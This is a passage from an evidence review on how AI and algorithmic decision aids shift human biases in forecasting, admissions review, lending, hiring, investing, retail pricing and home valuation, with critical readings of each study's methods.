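In an experiment published by *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, managers who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than those who talked with colleagues. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock with colleagues in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone gave a new forecast.

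According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), a report on the technology news site Dataconomy, two groups of executives began with similar expectations, but those who used ChatGPT ended up more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate than those who talked to their peers.

The finding about optimism is better supported than the one about accuracy. Everyone forecast the same stock for the same month, so there was only one outcome to judge accuracy against. If Nvidia's shares had soared that month, the same optimistic forecasts might have looked accurate. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without ChatGPT or colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much ChatGPT raised people's forecasts and how much colleagues held them down.

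There is independent evidence of this push. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models expect recent price trends to continue, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. Expecting a trend to continue would do harm when forecasting from a chart of a stock that had risen steeply. Colleagues may also be too optimistic, but one of them can object during a discussion.

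### Changing the order of the cases

The systems described so far all gave people something they could copy, such as a plan, a rating or a forecast. Software can also change only the order in which a person sees cases. This could help people who judge one file after another, because each decision may affect the next. *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) treats a reviewer's recent decisions as an anchor, even though no number is involved. In its example, a reviewer admits a borderline candidate after a string of weak applications, but would have rejected the same candidate after a string of strong ones.

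Researchers studied 26,174 decisions by 117 academics who reviewed applicants to a graduate programme at a large US university. They treated the admissions committee's final decision as the correct answer. For a comparison that the order of applicants could not influence, they trained a standard classification algorithm to predict the committee's decision from 305 facts about each applicant, and it was right 98 per cent of the time. The longer a reviewer had gone without admitting anyone, the less clearly the algorithm's prediction matched the reviewer's next decision.

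Their first remedy corrects decisions afterwards:

1. Count the decisions since the reviewer last admitted someone. Call this number *x*.
2. Turn the count into a probability that the reviewer is anchored, 1 − *λe*^(−*λx*), where *λ* is a constant fitted to the data. The longer the run of rejections, the higher the probability.
3. Make a random draw with that probability to decide whether to treat this decision as anchored.
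4. If the draw says "anchored" and the algorithm would admit the applicant, change the reviewer's rejection to an admission. In every other case, keep the reviewer's decision.

The procedure raised agreement with the committee by about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose from 90 to 97 per cent among applicants the committee admitted and stayed at 84 per cent among those it rejected. The gain is weak evidence of reduced anchoring, because the procedure replaces some rejections with the output of an algorithm trained to predict the committee's decisions. Agreement would probably have risen whichever rejections were replaced, and Echterhoff and colleagues did not test this by replacing the same number at random. The committee had also seen the reviewers' recommendations, so its decisions were not an independent check.

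A stranger problem is that the rule can only turn rejections into admissions, so it can't undo the mistake in the researchers' own example, where a reviewer admits someone too easily after a run of weak files. The researchers also applied the correction to a second dataset, on product reviews, and reported better agreement on negative cases as well as positive ones. The published formula can't produce that result, so they must have done more than apply it.

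The second remedy works while the person is still deciding. It repeats the following steps for each case:

1. The classification algorithm predicts whether each remaining case is strong or weak.
2. A neural network designed for sequences takes in the person's decisions so far, together with the algorithm's predictions for those cases, and learns to predict the person's next decision. The researchers treat the network's internal state as a measure of how anchored the person is.
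3. A program trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with a numerical reward, picks the next case. It earns more reward the lower the anchoring measure stays over the whole sequence.
4. The person sees that case, without any advice, and decides.

Experimenting on real applicants would have been unethical, so Echterhoff and colleagues tested the live version on crowd workers. Ninety people read product reviews and said whether each product interested them. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reviewer's star rating.

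| Order of the reviews | Agreement on negative reviews | Agreement on positive reviews | Correlation between run of rejections and next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 58% | −0.22 |
| Alternating strong and weak | 84% | 74% | −0.20 |
| Learned order (deep Q-network) | 89% | 76% | −0.19 |
| Learned order (actor-critic) | 89% | 71% | −0.15 |

The learned orders raised overall agreement by about 7 percentage points, and simple alternation raised it by 3. No test shows whether the differences between the orders are larger than expected by chance. The experiment's standard for a correct answer is also questionable, because it marks someone with no interest in gardening as wrong for sensibly turning down a five-star gardening book.

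The last column is the researchers' measure of bias, but it also reflects how hard each person is to please. People who are harder to please have long runs of rejections, and their next decision is also likely to be a rejection. Pooling them with people who like nearly everything produces a negative correlation even if no decision influenced another. If the researchers are right, some of the −0.22 must come from anchoring, but the figure doesn't show how much.

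Reordering still has an advantage over giving advice. The system displays no valuation or recommendation to copy, so any improvement has to come from the person's own judgement of the case. People could take the order as a hint if they noticed that a strong case tends to follow a weak one, and Echterhoff and colleagues admit that it is difficult to tell what strategy their programs follow. The method also needs a batch of cases to choose from, so it would suit an annual admissions round or a set of supplier reviews better than loan applications that arrive one at a time.

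### Whose answer counts as correct

These experiments scored people against very different standards, which makes their results hard to add up.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cristofaro and colleagues, market entry | Anchoring, confirmation bias and overconfidence | None |
| Cristofaro and colleagues, vacuum cleaner | Experts' scores for ideas | None |
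| *Beyond Black Boxes* | Managers' beliefs and experts' ratings | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Distance from the credit rating on file | A rating company's judgement |
| Echterhoff and colleagues, admissions | Agreement with the committee | A committee's judgement |
| Echterhoff and colleagues, products | Agreement with the star rating | Another customer's opinion |
| Nvidia forecasts | Distance from the later share price | The market price |
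| Business owners | Sales and profits | The firm's own results |

In the credit experiments, the researchers measured accuracy against the ratings in a commercial database, which they had also used to train the AI. The accuracy of the AI's users therefore depended on how closely they agreed with the rating company. Only later defaults could show whether the company had judged the borrowers well.

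Only the experiments that used Nvidia's share price and the business owners' accounts measured results against facts that did not depend on anyone's opinion. In both, AI brought no gain on average. Two experiments are too few to establish a pattern, and the Nvidia experiment covers a single month of a single stock. But of all this work, these two come closest to the way a firm finds out whether its managers decided well.

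## Group-blind and fairness-aware recommendations in lending and hiring

A lender may trust people of one religion too readily, and an employer may overlook women for heavy work. Group-blind software can counter such biases by not using people's social group when it ranks or matches them. Fairness-aware software instead uses group information to meet a stated fairness criterion, such as equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist.

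Suppose four men and four women apply for a job. Past customers' ratings give the men scores of 90, 88, 86 and 80, and the women 85, 84, 83 and 78. A group-blind system that shortlists the four highest scores picks three men and one woman. A fairness-aware system with an equal-numbers rule picks the two highest-scoring men and the two highest-scoring women, so the woman with 84 replaces the man with 86.

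If the customers rated everyone fairly, the employer loses two points under the rule. If they marked every woman down by four points, the women deserve 89, 88, 87 and 82, and the fairness-aware shortlist contains the four best applicants. The group-blind system passes on the customers' prejudice, because it can't compare the ratings of men and women.

A system can also pick up a person's group indirectly. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) distinguishes protected features, such as gender, from proxy features that can stand in for them. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, argue that anti-discrimination law forbids models from using protected features in predictions, even to reduce bias.

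### Lending to strangers in India

The main evidence on a group-blind system in real use comes from Faircent, an Indian platform where individuals lend their own money to strangers. In *How costly are cultural biases?*, D'Acunto, Ghosh and Rossi (2023) compared loans that lenders made alone with loans the same lenders made after seeing automated matches. Lenders choosing alone favoured borrowers from their own group, with defaults 8 per cent higher and returns 7.3 percentage points lower.

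A working-paper version by D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues (2022) describes how the platform works. Faircent checks each borrower and sets the interest rate, so lenders decide only whom to fund and how much to lend. Lenders who browse see the borrower's name, location, occupation and risk category. Faircent does not ask about religion or caste, but a surname usually reveals religion and sometimes suggests caste.

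In 2018 Faircent introduced a robo-adviser called Auto Invest. The lender decides how much to invest through it and how to split that amount among low-, medium- and high-risk loans. Without using religion or caste, the tool proposes the borrowers in each category whose loans are closest to full funding. The lender can replace any proposed borrower.

The study covers 2,818 lenders between January 2018 and March 2020. Before adopting the tool, Hindu lenders made 12 per cent of their loans to Muslims, and Muslim lenders made 18 per cent. After adoption, both figures were 13 per cent, which matches the share of Muslims among borrowers. The change for Hindus, who made up 99 per cent of the lenders, was only about one percentage point.

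The caste bias was larger. Shudras, the lowest of the four main Hindu castes, received 31 per cent of loans overall, both before and after adoption. But among borrowers whose caste was easiest to recognise, their share was 17 per cent when lenders chose alone and rose to about the same level as among other borrowers once lenders had the tool. Shudra lenders also avoided recognisable Shudra borrowers.

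### What the bias cost

Loans to a lender's own religious group were 2.4 percentage points more likely to default, a relative difference of 8 per cent given that about 30 per cent of loans defaulted. After adopting the tool, lenders' total returns rose by an average of 7.3 points in the sample used to study caste and 4.5 points in the sample used to study religion.

Some of these gains may be unrelated to bias, because a tool that picks safer loans would help an unbiased lender too. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore compared favoured borrowers with avoided ones. Hindu lenders' returns on loans to Hindus rose by 4.3 points, while their returns on loans to Muslims did not change significantly. Before adoption, their Muslim borrowers had been 4.6 points less likely to default than their Hindu ones. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the riskiness of each loan. Hindu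 lenders seem to have accepted risky Hindu borrowers but only the safer Muslim ones.

The caste results do not fit this explanation as well. After adoption, returns on loans to Shudras rose at least as much as returns on loans to others, so the 7.3-point gain may come largely from safer lending in general. The 4.5-point gain is a better guide to what bias cost, but the analysis of returns includes only loans that had closed by March 2020. Nearly 80 per cent of all the loans date from 2019 or early 2020, and a typical two-year loan from that period could have closed by then only if the borrower repaid early or fell badly behind. This could distort a comparison of returns before and after adoption in either direction.

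### Mistaken beliefs or dislike?

Some lenders knowingly give up money to avoid a group they dislike, while others lose money without realising it because they wrongly believe the group is less likely to repay. D'Acunto and colleagues favour the second explanation, mainly because lenders could replace the borrowers they were matched with but rarely did, even when those borrowers came from groups they had previously avoided.

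The working paper gives two more reasons to think the bias came from stereotypes rather than dislike. Lenders with a stronger bias were no less likely to adopt the tool, though people who wanted to avoid a group might be expected to avoid a group-blind system. Shudra lenders also discriminated against Shudras more than higher-caste lenders did, which looks more like an absorbed stereotype than dislike of their own caste.

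Lenders rarely override the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems about whether they dislike certain groups of borrowers. In a conference response to the paper, Kabir (2023) pointed out that lenders may accept whatever the tool proposes because it is the default. He also asked whether they see the surnames of proposed borrowers and whether they have to approve each match. If they never see a name, accepting a match is not evidence about dislike. An earlier version of the study by D'Acunto, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) notes that users of robo-advisers for shares and debts rarely change the proposals either, which also suggests inertia. The data don't record which loans came through Auto Invest, so they can't show whether lenders accepted or rejected individual matches.

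Hindu lenders were also more biased against Muslims if they lived in states with more Hindu-Muslim riots or more support for the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, even though most of their borrowers lived elsewhere. This is good evidence that the bias came from the lenders' surroundings rather than the borrowers' finances. But hostility could produce this pattern at least as easily as mistaken beliefs.

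### Lenders who chose the tool

Faircent did not assign Auto Invest at random, and the study includes only lenders who adopted it at some point. If lenders tended to adopt it after an unusually bad run, their returns would probably have recovered anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues argue that an outside event, such as a change in the economy, would have pushed all lenders in the same direction, whereas Hindu lenders moved towards Muslim borrowers and Muslim lenders moved away from them. This is good evidence that the tool changed who received loans, though it relies on a small number of Muslim lenders. It is weaker evidence that the tool raised returns. The results also don't show how the tool would affect lenders who never wanted it.

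Lenders who invested less than 40 per cent of their money through Auto Invest showed no significant change in whom they funded. The tool most likely replaced biased choices with group-blind ones, while the lenders' own bias remained in the loans they still chose themselves.

### Fair rankings and persistent preferences

Hiring sites usually rank candidates and leave the choice to the employer. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested a fairness-aware ranking with 1,079 people acting as employers. Participants saw ten real workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and chose four in order of preference. They did this for moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. Each list had seven men and three women, with the women mostly near the bottom.

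The fair ranking fills each position with the highest-scoring worker available, subject to limits that keep each gender close to a target share. The target for women was 42 per cent, their share of workers on the site. The rule moved the three women up to second, fourth and sixth place. For moving jobs, the share of participants whose first choice was a woman rose from 10 to 28 per cent. A random order produced 22 per cent, so no longer putting women at the bottom accounted for much of the gain.

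The researchers also ran a version with every gender label swapped, so that three men had the records and positions of the three women. The table shows what percentage of all four choices went to these three workers.

| | Women, site's order | Women, fair order | Men, site's order | Men, fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 23.3 | 28.5 | 26.2 | 30.9 |
| Event staffing | 29.9 | 32.4 | 25.4 | 27.6 |
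| Shopping | 28.5 | 32.9 | 25.6 | 28.7 |

The fair ranking helped the minority get work in every row, but it hardly changed employers' preferences between men and women. In moving jobs, women trailed men with identical records by 2.9 points under the site's order and 2.4 points under the fair ranking. In the other two jobs, women kept their lead.

It also helped less when the women had completed far fewer jobs than the men. In that set of workers, women's share of moving jobs rose only from 16.5 to 18.4 per cent, while it rose from 11.9 to 21.6 per cent in a set where the records were similar. Some participants applied their own ideas of fairness, such as favouring one gender for one job and making up for it in another.

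### Balanced shortlists

Changing who appears on a list is simpler than reordering it. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked more than 4,900 people to recommend four of eight fictional candidates to a friend. They randomly assigned male and female names to the biographies, so any consistent preference for one gender had to come from the participants.

With four men and four women on the list, people showed no significant bias in 10 of 14 professions, including plumbing, where women make up only 3.5 per cent of the workforce. In seven of those ten, they also showed no significant bias when the list was a quarter or three-quarters female. The balanced list therefore changed the supply of candidates rather than correcting a bias, since these participants had little bias to correct.

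However, each list had only about 100 raters. By chance, an unbiased group of that size could easily choose women up to 4 percentage points more or less often than expected, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference.

Gender preferences persisted for the other four professions. When the lists were balanced, women received 60 per cent of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58 per cent for nannies, but 45 per cent for dermatologists and 47 per cent for urologists. Participants still preferred female obstetrician-gynaecologists when the lists were three-quarters male or three-quarters female, and said that a friend would probably want a woman for this role. Whether software should override such a preference depends on patients' wishes as much as on bias.

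### When the recommendation carries its own bias

In their 2022 experiment, Peng and colleagues added a recommendation for each candidate. Participants read a list of eight short biographies and tried to pick the four people who belonged to a given occupation, such as the surgeons in a group of surgeons and physicians. Each list had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Some participants worked alone, while others saw the picks of a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or a random draw.

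The table shows how much more often people correctly picked women than men, in percentage points. A negative number means they did better at recognising men. In these rows, only gaps of 9 points or more are statistically significant.

| | Alone | With random picks | With neural network | With word-count model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 9 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Teacher | 10 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −13 | −3 | −16 |

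People's bias shrank until it was no longer significant when they used the neural network. With the word-count model, the gap for surgeons grew to 16 points, the same as in the model's own picks, so the model's bias replaced people's own, which had been small and uncertain.

Participants accepted 70 to 81 per cent of the word-count model's wrong picks, depending on the occupation, compared with 50 to 66 per cent of the network's. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, since unaided people got 39 to 48 per cent of their selections wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the simpler model more because they found it easier to understand.

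The results for random picks weaken the case for the network as a remedy. Random advice also seemed to remove the bias about paralegals and teachers, and it produced a significant gap for surgeons although the picks themselves had almost none. Gaps of this size may therefore vary considerably by chance. The word-count model introduced more bias than the network, but an employer looking only at accuracy would have chosen it, because it raised the share of correct picks to between 66 and 75 per cent, compared with 61 to 70 per cent with the network.

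### Explanations that make a system look fair

Explanations might help people notice bias in the advice they follow. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this by asking people whether short biographies described professors or teachers. One model relied on gendered words and another on words relevant to the job. Both gave identical recommendations, and their errors followed the stereotype that professors are men. Some participants saw the most influential words highlighted, and others saw no explanation.

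Explanations did not make participants more accurate or help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. When the highlighted words were gendered, participants overrode the model more often and classed more women as professors, whether or not the model was right, and the difference in error rates between men and women narrowed. When the highlighted words looked relevant, participants followed the gender stereotype and the difference widened.

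Error rates can even out without anyone judging better. If someone correctly reclassifies five women as professors and wrongly reclassifies five others, their accuracy stays the same, but their mistakes about women no longer all go in one direction. The experiment also shows a danger of group-blind systems, because participants considered the model that avoided gendered words fairer and challenged it less, even though it made the same stereotyped errors as the other model.

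### Bidding for rooms

Wang, Liang and Yin studied the same problem in pricing decisions in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*. Participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in real Airbnb listings in New York. They could not see the host's asking price. If they bid at least that much, the bid succeeded and they earned half of what was left of the client's budget, so the best strategy was to predict the asking price and bid just above it. Each listing stated whether the host was Black or White.

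Four of the five groups saw a model's price prediction. The researchers trained a high-bias model on past prices without a fairness constraint, and a fairness-aware, low-bias model that had to give nearly the same spread of predictions for Black and White hosts. Half of the people who saw each model's predictions also saw feature attributions, shown as colours, that revealed how much the host's race affected the prediction.

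The analysis covers 459 people. Those with no model or the low-bias model bid about the same for Black and White hosts. In a direct comparison of two very similar listings, people with the high-bias model typically bid 3.2 per cent of the budget less for the Black host, or about $6 on a $200 budget. With the low-bias model, the difference was 0.8 per cent. The high-bias model introduced bias where there had been little to reduce.

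Explanations made the unfairness worse. Across both models, the typical gap in that comparison was zero without explanations and 3.6 per cent with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people took the colours as a justification for lower bids. Gendered words had the opposite effect in the professor experiment, and the payoffs may explain the difference. Black hosts in the data asked less for comparable listings, an average of $135 a night compared with $162, so bidders had a financial reason to follow the high-bias model. The Indian lenders lost money by discriminating, and correcting them made lending both fairer and more profitable. In the rental market, fairness and the bidder's profit can conflict, and only a fairness-aware system prioritises fairness when they do.

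Participants then made ten more bids without a model, and the differences between the groups disappeared. They had seen only ten predictions and had not learned whether their bids succeeded, so the experiment can't show what months of biased advice would do. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) proposes an AI that guides people towards making fair decisions themselves instead of showing them its predictions. The same kind of test would suit this AI, because if the guidance works, people should still decide more fairly after they stop using it.

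## Records of robo-advisers and pricing software in use

Faircent's lenders were investing their own money, and the platform would have recorded their loans whether or not anyone studied them. Brokerages, shops and property websites keep similar records. These records show how people use decision support systems outside an experiment, but people choose whether to use the systems, so users may differ from non-users.

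### A portfolio optimiser in India

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a free robo-adviser that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. The tool loads a client's shares and searches for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe asset divided by the portfolio's volatility. It can add up to 15 heavily traded shares that the brokerage picks. It then lists the trades needed to reach the new mix, and the client can approve them all with one click. About 4 per cent of the clients who traded during the study period used it, and the typical user did so once.

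The researchers looked for three biases in the trading records. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell shares that have gained value more readily than shares that have lost value:

disposition effect = gains sold ÷ (gains sold + gains kept) − losses sold ÷ (losses sold + losses kept)

An investor who sells 2 of 10 winning shares and 1 of 10 losing shares scores 0.2 − 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Trend chasing is buying shares because their price just rose, and the researchers measured it by counting the days on which the price rose during the five trading days before a purchase. The rank effect is the tendency to sell the best and worst performers in a portfolio and ignore those in between.

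| | Before using the tool | Change after using it | Change relative to clients who missed a promotional call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect (percentage points) | about 2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Trend chasing (rising days out of five) | 2.45 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Rank effect, best performers (percentage points) | about 22 | −5.7 | −5.8 |
| Rank effect, worst performers (percentage points) | close to 0 | +0.7 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) |

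The disposition effect fell by about 30 per cent and the rank effect for the best performers by about 26 per cent. Trend chasing fell by only 1.2 per cent, but there was little to correct, since users had bought after slightly fewer rising days than falling ones. The tool may even encourage trend chasing over longer periods, which a five-day measure would miss. It estimates returns from only three years of prices, so it tends to favour shares that have risen a lot over those years.

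D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement could be mechanical, because the optimiser's own trades should be free of these biases. Their records were also too short to show whether clients gradually learned to trade better.

The disposition effect fell for about 60 per cent of the users who had shown the least of it and almost 85 per cent of those who had shown the most. The tool may have helped the most biased users most, but the same pattern could appear without it, because a few months of trades are a noisy measure of bias and someone who looked extremely biased in one period would probably look less so in the next.

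### Who gained and who only traded more

Clients who held shares in only one or two companies roughly doubled that number. Their portfolios became less volatile and their returns improved. Clients who already held shares in more than ten companies did not earn significantly better returns, but they traded more and paid more in fees. Across all users, monthly fees rose by 155 rupees, or about 15 per cent.

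The clients who could have gained most were the least likely to use the tool. The median user held shares in 11 companies, compared with 5 for the median non-user. Users also had more money invested and, before accounting for the tool, had picked slightly better shares, although both groups' purchases did worse than the market.

### The unanswered phone calls

Comparing each client before and after using the optimiser removes fixed differences between people, such as age or skill, but not changes in a client's attitude. A client who had just resolved to manage their money better might have both tried the optimiser and traded differently because of that resolve.

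To deal with this, D'Acunto and colleagues used the brokerage's records of phone calls. On certain days its human advisers rang clients to promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used the optimiser during the call with clients whom the advisers rang on the same day without reaching, and who did not use it in the next thirty days:

effect = (after − before, for clients reached) − (after − before, for clients missed)

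The reductions in bias held up, as the last column of the table shows. The number of companies held did not rise significantly on average, although it did for clients who had held few, and portfolio risk did not fall. Returns improved by an estimated 3.1 percentage points in a single month, compared with 0.5 in the simple before-and-after comparison. A gain that large is hard to believe for one round of rebalancing, which suggests that the two groups of clients differed in other ways.

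Li An of Tsinghua University, the paper's discussant at a conference, argued in *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"* (2018) that clients do not miss calls at random, because some ignore their broker to avoid advice. Among the clients who answered, the design also counts only those who agreed to try the tool, so it compares willing clients with a mixture of willing and unwilling ones.

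An also questioned the brokerage's motives, because good diversification advice should lead to little trading but brokerages earn fees when clients trade. An therefore wanted to judge the tool by the Sharpe ratio after fees. An also found it unclear why one recommendation about diversification would change how people sell winning shares, and the excitement of a new tool might wear off.

D'Acunto and colleagues treat the disposition effect as a mistaken belief that winners will soon fall and losers recover. An's last objection is that the leading explanations involve preferences, such as the pleasure of selling at a profit. If that is right, a smaller disposition effect shows that people behaved differently, but their improved returns are better evidence that they were better off. The published version of the study (2019) still reports declines in all three biases.

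### Turning down a helpful algorithm

An experiment can separate a person's trades from the algorithm's. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2021), in *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors*, had 409 students at the University of Pisa trade three invented shares for three weeks, with new prices every eight hours. Each share was in either a good state, with a 70 per cent chance of rising, or a bad one, with a 30 per cent chance, and had an 80 per cent chance of staying in the same state from one round to the next. This design made recent winners worth keeping and the disposition effect costly.

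Students traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose how to trade in the third. The algorithm took over every second round. One version blocked trading, while another bought or kept shares that were probably in the good state and sold the rest. Only some students could override the algorithm.

The disposition effect was 0.14 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, in the weeks with an algorithm. The difference disappeared when Gaudeul and Giannetti left out the algorithm's own trades. The students' portfolios improved, but there was little sign that their own trading decisions did.

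Only 37 per cent of the students chose the algorithm for the third week, although 68 per cent had earned more in the week when they had it. Adoption ranged from 27 per cent for the version that blocked trading and allowed no overrides to 43 per cent for the version that traded actively and allowed overrides. About 40 per cent of the less biased half adopted an algorithm, compared with 32 per cent of the more biased half. Gaudeul and Giannetti concluded that the people who needed help most were the least likely to accept it.

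Their later analysis of the experiment, *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (2023), qualifies this finding. A student's own trading style did not consistently affect adoption. What mattered most was how well the student had done alone compared with the algorithm's week. That comparison is a poor guide, because even the best algorithm's decisions were right only about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for doing nothing. A student who had a lucky week alone could easily reject a better strategy. This outcome bias makes people less likely to adopt a tool that would reduce their other biases.

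How an adviser presents itself may also matter. Back, Morana and Spann found in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* that a robo-adviser with human-like features reduced the disposition effect compared with a plain recommendation algorithm.

### A bias that enters through the questionnaire

Robo-advisers usually ask new clients how much risk they want to take and use the answers to make recommendations. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, tested whether the order of the answer options affects what people invest in. They worked with a large Chinese robo-adviser and randomly varied the order for 7,141 users.

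One question offered five investments, from a 4 per cent return with no loss to a 30 per cent return with a possible loss of 40 per cent. Half of the users saw the safest option first, and the rest saw the riskiest first.

| | Safest option first | Riskiest option first |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk score (18 to 89) | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| In the boldest of five categories | 48% | 57% |
| In the most cautious category | 4.5% | 2.2% |
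| Bought a portfolio the robo-adviser manages | 26% | 23% |

Users in the most cautious category are not allowed to buy shares, so the order of the options determined whether about 2 per cent of people could enter the stock market. Among those who bought a managed portfolio, people who saw the riskiest option first also put significantly more into the strategy called "Aggressive". This result is less certain than the result for scores, because fewer people who saw the riskiest option first bought anything. If the most cautious of them had dropped out, the remaining buyers would look bolder even if nobody had changed their mind.

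Neither order is correct, so the trial can't show which score was closer to a person's real appetite for risk. Yan and colleagues argue that people may have no fixed appetite for risk, much as Ariely and colleagues argued about the value of a keyboard. Yan and colleagues also found similar order effects in paper-style surveys, so the problem isn't unique to software. But the software gives everyone the same form, which spreads one bias across a large market.

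### Zara's managers and the clearance sale

In companies, employees with established habits often decide whether to follow the software. At the clothing chain Zara, a manager for each country sets price cuts every week during the end-of-season sale. Caro and Gallien (2011) helped Zara build software that forecasts demand and recommends prices to maximise revenue. In a controlled field experiment in all Belgian and Irish Zara stores in 2008, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6 per cent.

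When Zara introduced its pricing software elsewhere, managers often ignored the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found in *Believing in Analytics* (2023) that in the winter sale of 2010 managers followed 61.0 per cent of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 per cent in countries where franchises ran them. The managers' bonuses rose with revenue, so they had a financial reason to use good advice.

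The likely explanation is that managers were still following an old rule of thumb. Before the software arrived, they usually cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale, and their weekly reports still displayed stock levels prominently. For each extra week the stock was likely to last, managers in own-store countries were 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while managers' median cut was about 20 per cent. They were trying to sell all the stock, although a shop can earn more by leaving some clothes unsold.

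Own-store and franchise managers also responded differently to a heavier workload. With each additional price to set within a product group, own-store managers became 2.6 points more likely to override the software, and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely.

Zara changed the software's screen twice. In 2011 it added the figure the software was designed to maximise, clearance revenue as a share of the stock's full-price value. This had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year, which gave managers something to compare the current figure with. Adherence in the franchise countries rose by about 9.5 points relative to the own-store countries.

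Zara made each change everywhere at once, so own-store countries are an imperfect comparison group. Managers in those countries had helped to develop the software, and franchises started with lower adherence. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Ordinary fluctuation would produce some of this convergence.

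Following the software more often also may not lead to better decisions. The 2008 experiment gives good reason to think the recommended prices were better on average, and Zara's revenue measure was higher in 2013 than in 2010. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not test whether particular overrides lost money, so some may have been sensible.

### Home valuations that influence prices

The property website Zillow publishes an automated valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million American homes, and both buyers and sellers can see it. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, tracked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh to find out whether the Zestimate changes asking and sale prices.

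Fu and colleagues studied three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019, which suddenly changed the valuations of most homes while the homes themselves stayed the same. A simple correlation between valuations and prices wouldn't show whether valuations affect prices, because attractive homes have high valuations and high prices. When an update raised a valuation by 1 per cent, the seller's asking price rose by 0.73 per cent on average, or by 0.58 per cent in a stricter test limited to about a month on either side of each update. Once a home was on the market, a valuation 1 per cent higher raised its sale price by 0.08 per cent, with the asking price held fixed. The 0.08 per cent therefore leaves out any effect that the valuation has on the sale price through the asking price.

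Sellers who follow the valuation this closely are not necessarily biased. Zillow reports a typical error of 6.9 per cent for homes that are not for sale, so the valuation is decent information for an owner who has not sold a home in years. Zillow also meant the updates to make the valuations more accurate, so sellers who followed them may have been learning something.

Zillow feeds asking and sale prices back into its valuations, so an estimate that is too high could raise a seller's price. That price would then seem to confirm the estimate and raise the valuations of similar homes nearby. Fu and colleagues simulated a market of 10,000 homes and raised every valuation, by an average of 20 per cent. Prices jumped, then returned to their old level after about 60 simulated weeks, because each step in the cycle passed on only part of the error and averaging over many homes diluted it further.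 Local price shocks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic also faded within months, which fits the simulation.

The loop still makes the algorithm's accuracy harder to judge. Zillow reports a typical error of only 1.9 per cent for homes on the market, but those valuations already include the asking price, which the earlier valuation helped to set. Haag and colleagues' car experiment had a similar weakness, because the "true" price came from the adviser's own model.

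Temporary errors can still matter to people who buy or sell while they last. According to the dissertation *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, sellers whose homes Zillow had overvalued asked too much, then cut the price by 2 per cent and sold three days later on average. They were also more likely to withdraw the home. But those who did sell got more than the owners of similar homes that Zillow had undervalued, so the error shifted money from buyers to sellers.

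The overall effect may still be positive. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* found that the valuations helped buyers and sellers on average, because sellers who were surer of a home's value could wait for a buyer who really wanted it. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports gains of 5.94 per cent in buyers' surplus (what a home is worth to its buyer minus its price) and 4.36 per cent in sellers' profits. Poorer neighbourhoods gained more, even though the valuations there were less accurate, because people there had less information to begin with. Researchers cannot directly observe what a home is worth to its buyer, so the surplus figure depends on their assumptions about how the market works.

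### Combining records with experiments

Trading and sales records include consequences that online experiments leave out. Some of the Indian investors paid higher fees for no better returns, while participants in the car and house experiments could change their estimates for free. A Zestimate can influence the sales that Zillow uses for later valuations, but one participant's guess about an Audi had no effect on the next Audi's price. Records also show how few people use a tool when nobody presents it to them.

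Experimenters can show people a high or low anchor, choose a task with a known answer, and deliberately give bad advice, which a brokerage could hardly do to its clients. The Indian and Zara records contain no recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong when people received them. The records can therefore show whether people relied on the recommendations, but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

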